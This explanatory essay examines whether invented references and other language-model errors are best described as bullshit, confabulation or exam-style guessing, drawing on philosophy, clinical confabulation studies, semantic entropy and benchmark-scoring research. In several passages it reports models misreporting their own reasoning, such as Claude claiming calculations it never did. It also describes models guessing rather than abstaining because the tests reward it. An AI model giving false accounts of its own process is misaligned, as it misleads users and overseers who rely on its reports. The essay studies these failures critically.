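In October 2023, she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT wrote that Major had stepped too close to the edge of a pond on a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992 and tumbled in. It added that he came out soaked but smiling, and that the incident endeared him to the public. In November she used the same prompt, and ChatGPT replied that there was no record of the incident and that she might be misremembering.

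It looked to Fisher as if ChatGPT had started to check its answers. She adds in a footnote that it probably hadn't, because other users had still got false accounts from the same or similar prompts. Two answers couldn't have settled the question anyway, because Fisher's definition is about what happens before an answer appears, and we can't learn that from the answer alone. A model can write "there is no record of this" by the same process that it uses to write about a garden party, if training has made that reply more likely.

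Fisher mainly argues that checking is possible, and she concludes that language models can bullshit but don't have to. A program could compare its answer with published sources before showing it to the user, and remove or flag anything that looked wrong. It could also recognise a factual question at the start and send it to a search engine or to Wolfram|Alpha, which computes answers from stored data. Another way to check would be to look up a reference in PubMed.

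In her view, a model that checks its answers has stopped bullshitting, even if the answers are false or the sources are bad. People who repeat an error from a poor source aren't bullshitting either. She thinks a model that checked its answers and released only the false ones would be closer to lying.

Hicks and his colleagues are less impressed by such connections. They point out that a model writes its database queries by predicting likely words, just as it writes everything else, and then uses the results to make its reply more convincing. But if it copies a reference from a PubMed record, the article's existence has clearly affected what it writes. This seems to be a real difference from the Kallajoki case.

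It is less clear how much checking is enough. A system might look up every reference but never check whether the articles support the claims it cites them for. By Fisher's definition, it would be bullshitting about the claims but not the references. It is also unclear what counts as assessing a claim. Researchers have tried to measure whether a model has an internal belief about the truth of what it writes. If such a belief affected the output, this might count as an assessment, even without an outside source.

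### True answers and false ones

Gunkel and Coghlan also object, according to Wyatt, that a useful definition of bullshit should cover only some of what a model writes. Wyatt gives two examples. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, and none of the five it lists exists. In the other, he asks Claude to review a draft of his as a hard-headed referee for the philosophy journal *Mind* would, and it finds significant flaws he had missed. We would naturally call the list bullshit, but not the review.

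Hicks and his colleagues would call both a model's real references and its made-up ones bullshit, and they regard this as an advantage. Someone who thinks that a chatbot bullshits only when it is wrong may trust it whenever it sounds right. This is a reasonable warning, because a reader can't tell a real reference from a false one by how confidently the model presents it.

The bullshit view is less satisfactory as an explanation of false references. Indifference to the truth might help to explain why ChatGPT supplied references for a vitamin K mechanism that doesn't exist. But it can't explain why a model gets a famous paper right and an obscure one wrong, because on this view the model is equally indifferent to both. To explain that difference, we need to know what the model was trained on.

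Gunkel and Coghlan would rather judge the output, as Cohen did, by looking for faults such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic and shallowness. Wyatt thinks they leave the details too vague and proposes his own definition, which simplifies one of Cova's. For Cova, bullshit seems valuable at first but turns out to be empty, like a menu that describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas". For Wyatt, an assertion is bullshit if someone or something offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This definition counts ChatGPT's list as bullshit, but not Claude's review.

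Wyatt then says a system is bullshitting when it is running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Whether a system is bullshitting therefore depends on the model and the question. Suppose developers train a model only on medical articles and train it to answer every question. If someone asks it when Sally Hemings was born, it will probably produce bullshit. A model that has learned a great deal about early American history, and that answers only when it has the information, probably won't.

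His definition of bullshit also covers some things it shouldn't. A doctor may examine a patient carefully and still reach a wrong and useless diagnosis, but it would be strange to call that diagnosis bullshit. Maya's garbled reference might count as well, although she was trying to name a real report. If "bullshit" describes a fault in the output, it can't also be the cause of that fault. Wyatt accepts this, and treats gaps in the training data, the model's architecture and badly written prompts as separate questions.

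Wyatt also admits that a more sophisticated account of the process might be selective enough. Fisher's definition is already somewhat selective, but it separates answers a system has checked from answers it hasn't. A lucky guess is still bullshit by her definition, and an error from a bad source isn't.

### Models trained to get things right

The first premise of the original argument is about design, so it may become less true as developers change how they train models. Routledge compares a model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps us find geographic north. Given the words "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", a model only has to find the most likely next word, which also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and later tuning. Routledge concludes that it is misleading to call the model indifferent to truth.

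Hicks and his colleagues agree that likely sentences are often true, but they regard this as incidental to the model's function. A compass maker, by contrast, intends the needle to help people find north. So the comparison between a model and a compass works only if accuracy is part of the model's function rather than a side effect.

Routledge discusses functions in a longer academic paper, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025). He complains that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan address the original argument on its own terms only partially or not at all. The complaint has some merit, since Fisher and Wyatt both change the definition of bullshit. A critic who argues about function can keep the definition and question whether models meet it.

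One theory of function that Routledge draws on is the philosopher Larry Wright's, from 1973, which holds roughly that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. If developers keep versions of a model that answer correctly and discard versions that don't, accuracy is part of why the current version exists, so by Wright's theory it would be one of the model's functions. The same goes for abstaining and for searching an index before giving a reference, if developers train the model to do these things because they prevent errors. Since Hicks and his colleagues use selection to argue that a model may have the aims of a hard bullshitter, they can't easily object to using it here.

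Defenders of the view that language models bullshit could reply that training selects for whatever the raters take to be accurate. An invented reference that nobody looks up earns as much reward as a real one. The severity of this serious problem depends on what the developers check. They can easily find out whether an article exists, but it is harder to tell whether it supports a claim.

According to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan also think it is misleading to describe models as wholly indifferent to truth if developers have tuned them for correctness. Such tuning may not always help. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats indifference to truth as measurable in a model, and links RLHF to more of it. If this is right, it supports the worry about training that rewards pleasing answers, and it undermines the simplest version of the original argument, that a model is indifferent because it can't care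 about anything, since that kind of indifference couldn't increase.

The description of models as text predictors suits a model that has had only pre-training, and it is a fair account of ChatGPT writing references from memory in early 2023. It fits less well for a system that its developers have trained to search and to abstain. Such a system may still answer some questions from memory, so how well the description fits can also vary from one answer to the next.

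### The effect of the word on students

Hicks and his colleagues also hoped the word "bullshit" would put students off using ChatGPT. Routledge thinks efforts to discourage them will fail. He cites a 2025 survey in which 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53 per cent the year before. In another study, researchers at the University of Reading submitted coursework written by AI, and 94 per cent of it went undetected.

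He argues that calling every output bullshit encourages universities to ban AI or design assessments around it, when they would do better to teach students how it works and how to question what it produces. He prefers narrower terms for particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for explanations that sound confident but have no basis.

Even if the word has bad effects in universities, the claim that models bullshit could still be true. The two aims also conflict less than Routledge suggests. A lecturer who tells students that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth can also show them how to look up each reference. Routledge's figures show that many students use these tools and that markers often fail to notice, but not what students do after a lecturer tells them that ChatGPT is bullshit.

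## The view that language models confabulate

Some writers who dislike the word "hallucination" prefer "confabulation". Neurologists and psychiatrists use it for patients who tell false stories about their own lives and believe them. Psychologists also use it for healthy people who give false reasons for what they have just done. These two kinds of confabulation are quite different in the evidence for them and in their resemblance to a made-up reference.

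### False memories after brain damage

*Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, who has a poor memory because of damage to the front of his brain. He correctly says he is married with four children, but he says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. When asked how he got four children in four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He defends one falsehood with another, as a liar might, but he isn't lying. He has no reliable memory of his marriage, and he believes the plausible story he has put in its place.

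The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff first described confabulation, in patients with amnesia. Korsakoff syndrome is a severe loss of memory that usually follows a lack of vitamin B1 in heavy drinkers. In 1901, Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which seem to cover a gap in memory. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, people often fill these gaps with real memories from another time.

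Michael Kopelman revised the terms in 1987, and clinicians still use his version. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* explains that a provoked confabulation answers a direct question, while a spontaneous one comes without any outside prompt. Both of Henry's false answers were provoked. Kopelman also found that healthy people make errors like provoked confabulations when their memory is weak. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites his work as part of the evidence that people without any disorder can confabulate under particular experimental conditions.

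*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* lists four kinds of confabulation distinguished by the neurologist Armin Schnider. When patients recall a story in a memory test, they may add details that weren't in it. They may say false but plausible things in conversation, which Schnider calls momentary confabulation. They may tell fantastic stories that make no sense. In the most serious kind, "behaviourally spontaneous" confabulation, they are also amnesic and disoriented, and they act on what they say.

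Schnider explains this last kind as a failure of the brain to sense whether a thought refers to the present. For example, a retired accountant may have a vivid and accurate memory of preparing for a meeting. If she can't sense that the memory is twenty years old, she may leave the hospital to attend the meeting. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* attributes both the disorientation and the confabulations to the same failure. On this account, the patient is mistaking a real memory for the present, not just filling a gap in her memory.

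People who say that models confabulate usually mean that the models fill gaps. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reviews the evidence for that idea in patients. A wish to fill gaps, or to avoid the embarrassment of having no answer, seems to account for some momentary confabulations, but researchers found no such link with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. *A neurophenomenological model* also gives evidence that confabulating patients answer "I don't know" to some unanswerable questions, which they wouldn't do if they filled every gap. So a model that invents an article when someone asks for one is most like a patient with provoked or momentary confabulation, and gap-filling explains only some of those cases.

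### False reasons from healthy people

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, the psychologists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient, P.S., who had had this operation. They showed a chicken claw only to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene only to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he answered with his left hemisphere, which controls speech and had not seen the snow. He said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

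That was one patient with a very unusual brain, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported something similar in ordinary shoppers. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position could have influenced them, virtually everyone said no, and many looked worried by the question. A larger study of 378 people with four different nightgowns also found a preference for the one on the right.

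In another experiment, 81 male students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. This pair was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs directly, about a third agreed that these had probably had an effect.

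Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the reasons for their actions from general beliefs about what makes people do such things, rather than observing those reasons. Their best evidence is that people who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. If the participants had observed what influenced them, their reports should have been more accurate than the readers' predictions.

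These experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson admit. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. In the word experiment, a student who said he named Tide because his mother used it may have been partly right, since the word pairs may only have tipped the balance. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to tell us about. For instance, a shopper may have correctly reported that the last pair felt softest without knowing why.

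This reply is harder to make about a later experiment. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

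Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even after counting what participants said later, the researchers put the total at no more than 26 per cent. Participants noticed swaps slightly more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike.

Most people went on to explain a choice they had never made. Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. A few participants instead mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were shown looked solemn, so part of their original reason had survived. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the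 Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, participants missed at least half of the swaps.

None of these participants had brain damage or lacked memories of their own lives. Their explanations were false because they lacked one piece of information, either what had influenced them or which face they had picked, and they supplied something sensible without noticing that it was missing.

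### Why writers apply the word to models

The Kallajoki reference looks like a confabulation in several ways. Someone asked for an article, the model had no suitable one to give, and it made one up from plausible parts. It wrote as fluently as when it is right, and nothing suggests it meant to deceive anybody.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue on medical grounds for the word "confabulation". They make the familiar objection to "hallucination" and add that a confabulation is a mistaken reconstruction that draws on existing knowledge, expectations and context. This fairly describes how a model assembles a false reference.

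They also claim that "confabulation" doesn't imply consciousness or subjective experience. This seems hasty, because they briefly define it as producing a false memory without intent to deceive, and people normally understand a memory as a state of mind. They add that the person confabulating doesn't recognise the details as incorrect, which would be odd to say of something that couldn't recognise anything. They do insist that they are using a metaphor and don't want to credit models with human traits.

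The rest of their metaphor is less persuasive. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right side of the brain, so Smith and colleagues compare a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, and a human supervisor to the missing right hemisphere. But a librarian catches a false reference by searching a catalogue, and Ali and Elawady's pilot showed that a program can do the same search. Catching false references therefore doesn't seem to require the sense of context that the metaphor assigns to the right hemisphere.

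The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has officially adopted the term "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines it as the production of confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. NIST's guidance on generative AI mentions "confabulated logic or citations" that supposedly justify an answer. The guidance also applies the term to output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts something the model wrote earlier.

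In a footnote, NIST reports complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. The same complaint applies to "confabulation", which is a human symptom. NIST's definition of the word avoids the problem because it describes only the output and its effect on users. But that makes it nearly as broad as the usual meaning of "hallucination", so we learn little about what has gone wrong by changing the word.

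### Asking the same question ten times

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give "confabulation" a much narrower meaning. A model confabulates when its answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to pick each token. In their example, a model is repeatedly asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

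They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and false answers given in pursuit of a reward. All of these may look the same to a user, but they have different causes and probably need different remedies.

To find arbitrary answers, they measure "semantic entropy", which is a number for how widely the meanings of a model's answers vary. The program first asks the same question several times. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement. Finally, the program calculates

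H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group and ln is the natural logarithm. This is a simplified version for models that don't reveal their token probabilities. The full version uses those probabilities to weight the groups, and the two perform similarly.

Suppose a user wants the article that first described a certain rare disease, and the program puts the question to the model in ten separate conversations. Five answers name a 1962 article by Meyer, three name one by Okafor and two name one by Lindqvist. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

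−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03.

The result would have been 0 if all ten answers had named Meyer's article, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they had named ten different articles. The grouping matters because a model can cite the same article as "Meyer (1962)" in one answer and "Meyer's paper of 1962" in another. A program that treated every new wording as a new answer could give a score of 2.30 to a model that had named the same article ten times.

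A score of 1.03 indicates that the model's answer to this question depends partly on chance, so the system might do better to abstain or search an index. The user can't tell from the score which reference is false, and Meyer's article may well exist and be the right one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, biomedical questions and simple mathematics, with ten answers per question. If a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the method would rate the right one as more reliable about 79 per cent of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task. The rate was about 69 per cent for ordinary entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning, and would be 50 per cent by chance. The models tested were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. These are now old, so the figures are better evidence for the method than for how often current models confabulate.

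The program can also group answers wrongly. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year and others the exact date. The program put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. References would be prone to the same error, since one answer might give only an author and year and another the full details.

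A request for "five articles on homocysteine and bone" raises another difficulty, because it has many correct answers. A model could list different real articles each time and get a high score. Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar problem with biographies. They split the text into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions repeatedly. For a reference, one could ask who wrote an article with a given title.

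Some false references would still go undetected. A model that had learned the non-existent Van der Geer paper from hundreds of bibliographies might cite it ten times out of ten and score 0, so by this definition it wouldn't be confabulating. When Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT for newer references and got the same titles back, they weren't properly testing consistency, because the first list was still in the conversation and the model could copy from it.

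### A model's account of its own addition

The shoppers and the people with the photographs made false statements about themselves, whereas a made-up reference is a false statement about the literature. A model's arithmetic offers a closer parallel to their statements. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found that one process estimated the total while another, running in parallel, worked out its last digit exactly. A total in the nineties and a last digit of 5 give the correct answer, 95.

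When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, then carry the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. If so, the error closely resembles the one Nisbett and Wilson describe, because someone who had never seen inside Claude would also have guessed that it carried the one.

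The comparison with the stocking shoppers is limited, because they were wrong about an influence on a choice they remembered making, while it isn't clear that Claude retained anything about its calculation that it could have reported. Little in its training would have taught it to describe such parallel processes. Anthropic also says that its methods capture only a fraction of what a model computes, even on short prompts, and that some of what they show may be an artefact of the tools. The finding concerns one sum and a model that newer versions have long since replaced, so we can't infer from it how accurately current models describe themselves.

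Another of Anthropic's examples is harder to label. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Anthropic calls this bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense, because Claude just came up with an answer. But Claude also gave a false account of what it had done, so "confabulation" would fit at least as well. When the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it and invented steps to reach it. The same article uses "confabulate" for a model that recognises a person's name, knows nothing else about them and answers anyway.

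A chatbot could give the same kind of false account of how it found a reference. Suppose a chatbot without web access cites the made-up Kallajoki article and then says that it found the article by searching PubMed. It would be making a false claim about its own conduct as well as about the literature. A reader could expose the false reference by checking PubMed, but would have to know how the system worked to expose the false claim about the search.

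### Belief, memory and the normal state

Henry believes that his children are adopted. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, confabulating patients feel strongly that they are right, resist correction and act on their false memories. Their behaviour, as well as what they say, is therefore evidence that they are sincere. A chatbot's confident tone is much weaker evidence of sincerity, because developers can change the tone in post-training without changing the information stored in the model.

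ChatGPT's second list of references also doesn't look like the work of someone who believed the first. Henry stuck to his claim that he had been married for four months and changed his account of his children to fit it. But when the physicians wanted more recent articles, ChatGPT kept the titles and changed the years. A person who remembered an article from October 2002 wouldn't move it to a later year because somebody wanted a newer one.

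Semantic entropy makes the problem of belief worse. If a model names Meyer in one conversation and Okafor in the next, it is hard to tell which article it believes in. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 technical paper that uses "confabulation" in much the same way, takes such conflicting answers to show that the model has no stable underlying belief. That is almost the reverse of Henry's condition. It would be more plausible that a model believed in a false reference if it cited the same one every time, but Farquhar and colleagues' definition excludes that case.

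Clinical confabulation also involves memory, usually of the patient's own life. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, published in 2026, points out that a language model has no memory of events it has lived through. Some chatbots now store facts about a user between conversations, but these notes aren't part of a continuous sense of self. The paper concludes that human and machine confabulation are alike in observable behaviour but arise from fundamentally different mechanisms.

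People can know a reference as general knowledge, without remembering anything from their own past. Most people who know that Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species* can't remember learning it. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient, AB, who drank heavily and developed severe amnesia of Korsakoff's type. For several weeks she confabulated about general knowledge as well as her own life. She may not be typical, because her doctors later found that she also had cancer and concluded that its complications had contributed. But her case shows that confabulation isn't always autobiographical, so a model's lack of a personal past doesn't settle whether it can confabulate.

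A model's knowledge of an obscure article is more like the weak memory of Kopelman's healthy people. The training text contained little or nothing about the article, so the model never had much knowledge of it to damage. Among the three students who cited Jill Thompson, only Maya was confabulating in this sense, because she sincerely misremembered what she had read. If the Toronto student had sincerely mixed up two real professors, he would have had a good answer to the charge of acting "knowingly".

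Henry's false answers also depart from how his memory used to work. Hicks and his colleagues think a model has no such normal state to depart from, and NIST likewise calls confabulation a natural result of how developers design these models. If that is right, "confabulation" is misleading in the same way as "hallucination", since both words suggest that the model has malfunctioned.

The studies of healthy people weaken this objection. Participants explained photographs they hadn't chosen, and these explanations were very hard to tell apart from explanations of their real choices. Johansson and colleagues consider, but don't endorse, the radical view that people usually confabulate and that truthful reports are what need special proof. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can turn out to be true, which also makes the process more important than the result.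 Some models may have a normal state after all, since Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer unless something overrides this default.

Defenders and critics of the word "confabulation" can most easily agree that a model doesn't intend to deceive. This is informative about Henry, because he could have lied and didn't. But if a model can't intend anything, it lacks an intention to deceive only in the sense that a speaking clock does, and nobody would say that a clock running ten minutes slow was confabulating.

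The word "confabulation" also doesn't explain why a model answers when it has no article to cite. In patients, embarrassment may explain some provoked confabulations. Henry, for example, may have felt that a husband ought to know how long he had been married. A model presumably isn't embarrassed, so its made-up references need another explanation.

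## The view that models and students guess for the same reason

A chatbot that has no article to cite could answer "I don't know", but often doesn't. One explanation is that a guess scores at least as well as a blank on most tests. This explanation doesn't depend on embarrassment or an attitude to the truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

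One of their examples is a fabricated reference. In May 2025, they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT's answer was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT's answer had the right university and was only a year off, and all three titles suit Kalai's field.

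In their explanation, pre-training leaves a model with gaps in its knowledge and a tendency to fill them. Developers later judge the model by tests that give no credit for admitting a gap. The comparison with students concerns only the tests.

### Facts a model has seen once, or never

A model can learn to spell from patterns that recur across millions of words, but no pattern connects people's names with their birthdays. If a birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't work it out.

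This doesn't mean the model must get the birthday wrong. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and neither would one that only repeated sentences from an error-free text. But neither program would have learned to write like the training text, which is the aim of pre-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which imitates its training text well will make some errors, even if the text contains no falsehoods and many admissions of ignorance.

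The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the statements in the sorting test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible falsehoods. The result is

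error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − *V*/*E* − δ

where *V* is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces the statements it counts as valid and how often they occur in the source. A weather forecaster has a similar gap if she predicts rain more often than it rains. Pre-training tends to make δ small.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain woman's birthday, and ignore for now the possibility of abstaining. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it sorts every date as false. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so its sorting error rate is one half. In this case δ is zero, so when the model names a date it must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 (about 99.7 per cent) of the time. A blind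 guess among 365 dates is wrong about as often.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such unknown facts will come up by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a large sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many others. In their example, 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a pre-trained model should give false birthdays at least 20 per cent of the time.

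The errors in the proof come from people whose birthdays the model never saw, not from forgetting birthdays it saw only once. A model might remember every birthday it saw once and still meet the 20 per cent figure. The figure is approximate because the full formula subtracts a correction that shrinks as the sample grows, from nearly 12 percentage points for a million birthday statements to about 1.5 points for 100 million.

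The theory fits birthdays and capital cities better than it fits references. Many people's birthdays appear in the training data only once, in an obituary, whereas capitals appear often and models rarely get them wrong. Few published articles should appear only once, because researchers list their work on web pages and CVs and other researchers cite it. As Kalai and colleagues themselves point out, one would therefore expect few made-up references, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations.

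This doesn't refute the theorem, which only gives a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way of storing bibliographic details than a database. That is plausible, but much less precise than their explanation for birthdays.

### The arithmetic of a guess

Under the most common scoring rule, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. A student with a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

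An examiner can change this by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose she wants an answer only from students whose chance of being right is above some threshold *t*. She can deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and give zero for a blank. The expected score of a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

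With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A student with a 40 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points from a guess, so she should leave the question blank. At 80 per cent, she can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score with a 40% chance | Better choice |
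|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Guess |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | Blank |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | Blank |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | Blank |

The traditional penalty on multiple-choice exams follows the same formula. For a question with *k* options, examiners deduct 1/(*k* − 1) points, which is what the formula gives when *t* = 1/*k*. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point, and a blind guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. A student who can rule out one option has a 25 per cent chance and gains about 0.06 points on average by guessing. So the traditional penalty removes the expected gain from blind guesses but not from guesses based on a slight hunch.

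Kalai and colleagues list several large exams that deduct points for wrong answers or used to, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. Examiners presumably adopted these penalties because they thought students were guessing. But we can't infer from a penalty how students respond to it, because people don't always choose the option with the higher expected score. A nervous student who is 60 per cent sure of an answer might leave it blank and lose half a point, on average, by doing so.

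### What the tests reward in models

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know", but under its marking guide that answer might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

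OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini answered almost everything and was right on 24 per cent of questions and wrong on 75 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent, and was right on 22 per cent and wrong on 26 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first by two points. If the ranking also deducted one point for each wrong answer, the newer model would lead by 47.

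In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing errors and examined how scoring affects the case for using it. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. They tried this on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But with a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

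They then added the scoring rule to each question, which they call an "open rubric". When the instructions said that an abstention was worth half as much as a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty, the models abstained more even without the checking method. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at the stricter thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models without the checking method scored below zero on the penalty scale, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. The models adjusted to the rule, as a student would, but not nearly enough.

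None of this shows that benchmarks cause a model to guess. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed connection is that developers keep the methods and models that score well, and these tend to be the ones that guess. This is plausible, but developers also choose the training rewards and can decide which scores matter. Leaderboards may discourage developers from training models to abstain, but evidently they don't prevent it, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on this test.

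### When people feel they must answer

People also bluff outside exams. In the 2018 psychology paper *Antecedents of bullshitting*, Petrocelli tested whether people bullshit more when they feel they ought to have an opinion, and also when they expect to get away with it. He defined bullshitting as communicating with little or no regard for evidence, established knowledge or truth, which is slightly looser than Frankfurt's definition.

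In the first experiment, 594 people recruited online completed questionnaires and gave opinions about a man called Jim (Poynter, 2018). According to Discover's *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?*, Petrocelli was interested in the effects of how much participants knew about the subject, how obliged they felt to give an opinion, and how much their audience knew.

The Psychologist reports that people bullshitted more when they felt obliged to answer and when their audience knew little about Jim. The obligation mattered more. Uninformed participants who felt obliged to have an opinion bullshitted a lot, even when they knew their audience was better informed. The risk of exposure deterred those who felt no such obligation.

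In the second experiment, participants justified their views on subjects such as nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They bullshitted less when they had reason to think that others wouldn't accept it. In *The Roles of Expert Power and Legitimate Power in Bullshitting Behavior*, Connolly (2022) attributes this to accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others.

Both pressures exist in coursework. Students may have to list five sources, and an invented one will pass if the marker never looks them up. If Petrocelli's first result carries over, a student with four sources might invent a fifth even for a marker who knows the subject well. But his participants gave opinions about a stranger and about politics, and nobody asked them for a source. It is also harder to disprove an opinion about Jim than to find out that a book doesn't exist. The experiments support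 the idea that people bluff when silence is awkward, but they didn't measure how many would invent a reference.

### Training a model to abstain

Researchers can change a model's reward directly and see what happens. Several experiments do this with GRPO, a method that has a model answer the same question several times, scores each answer, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

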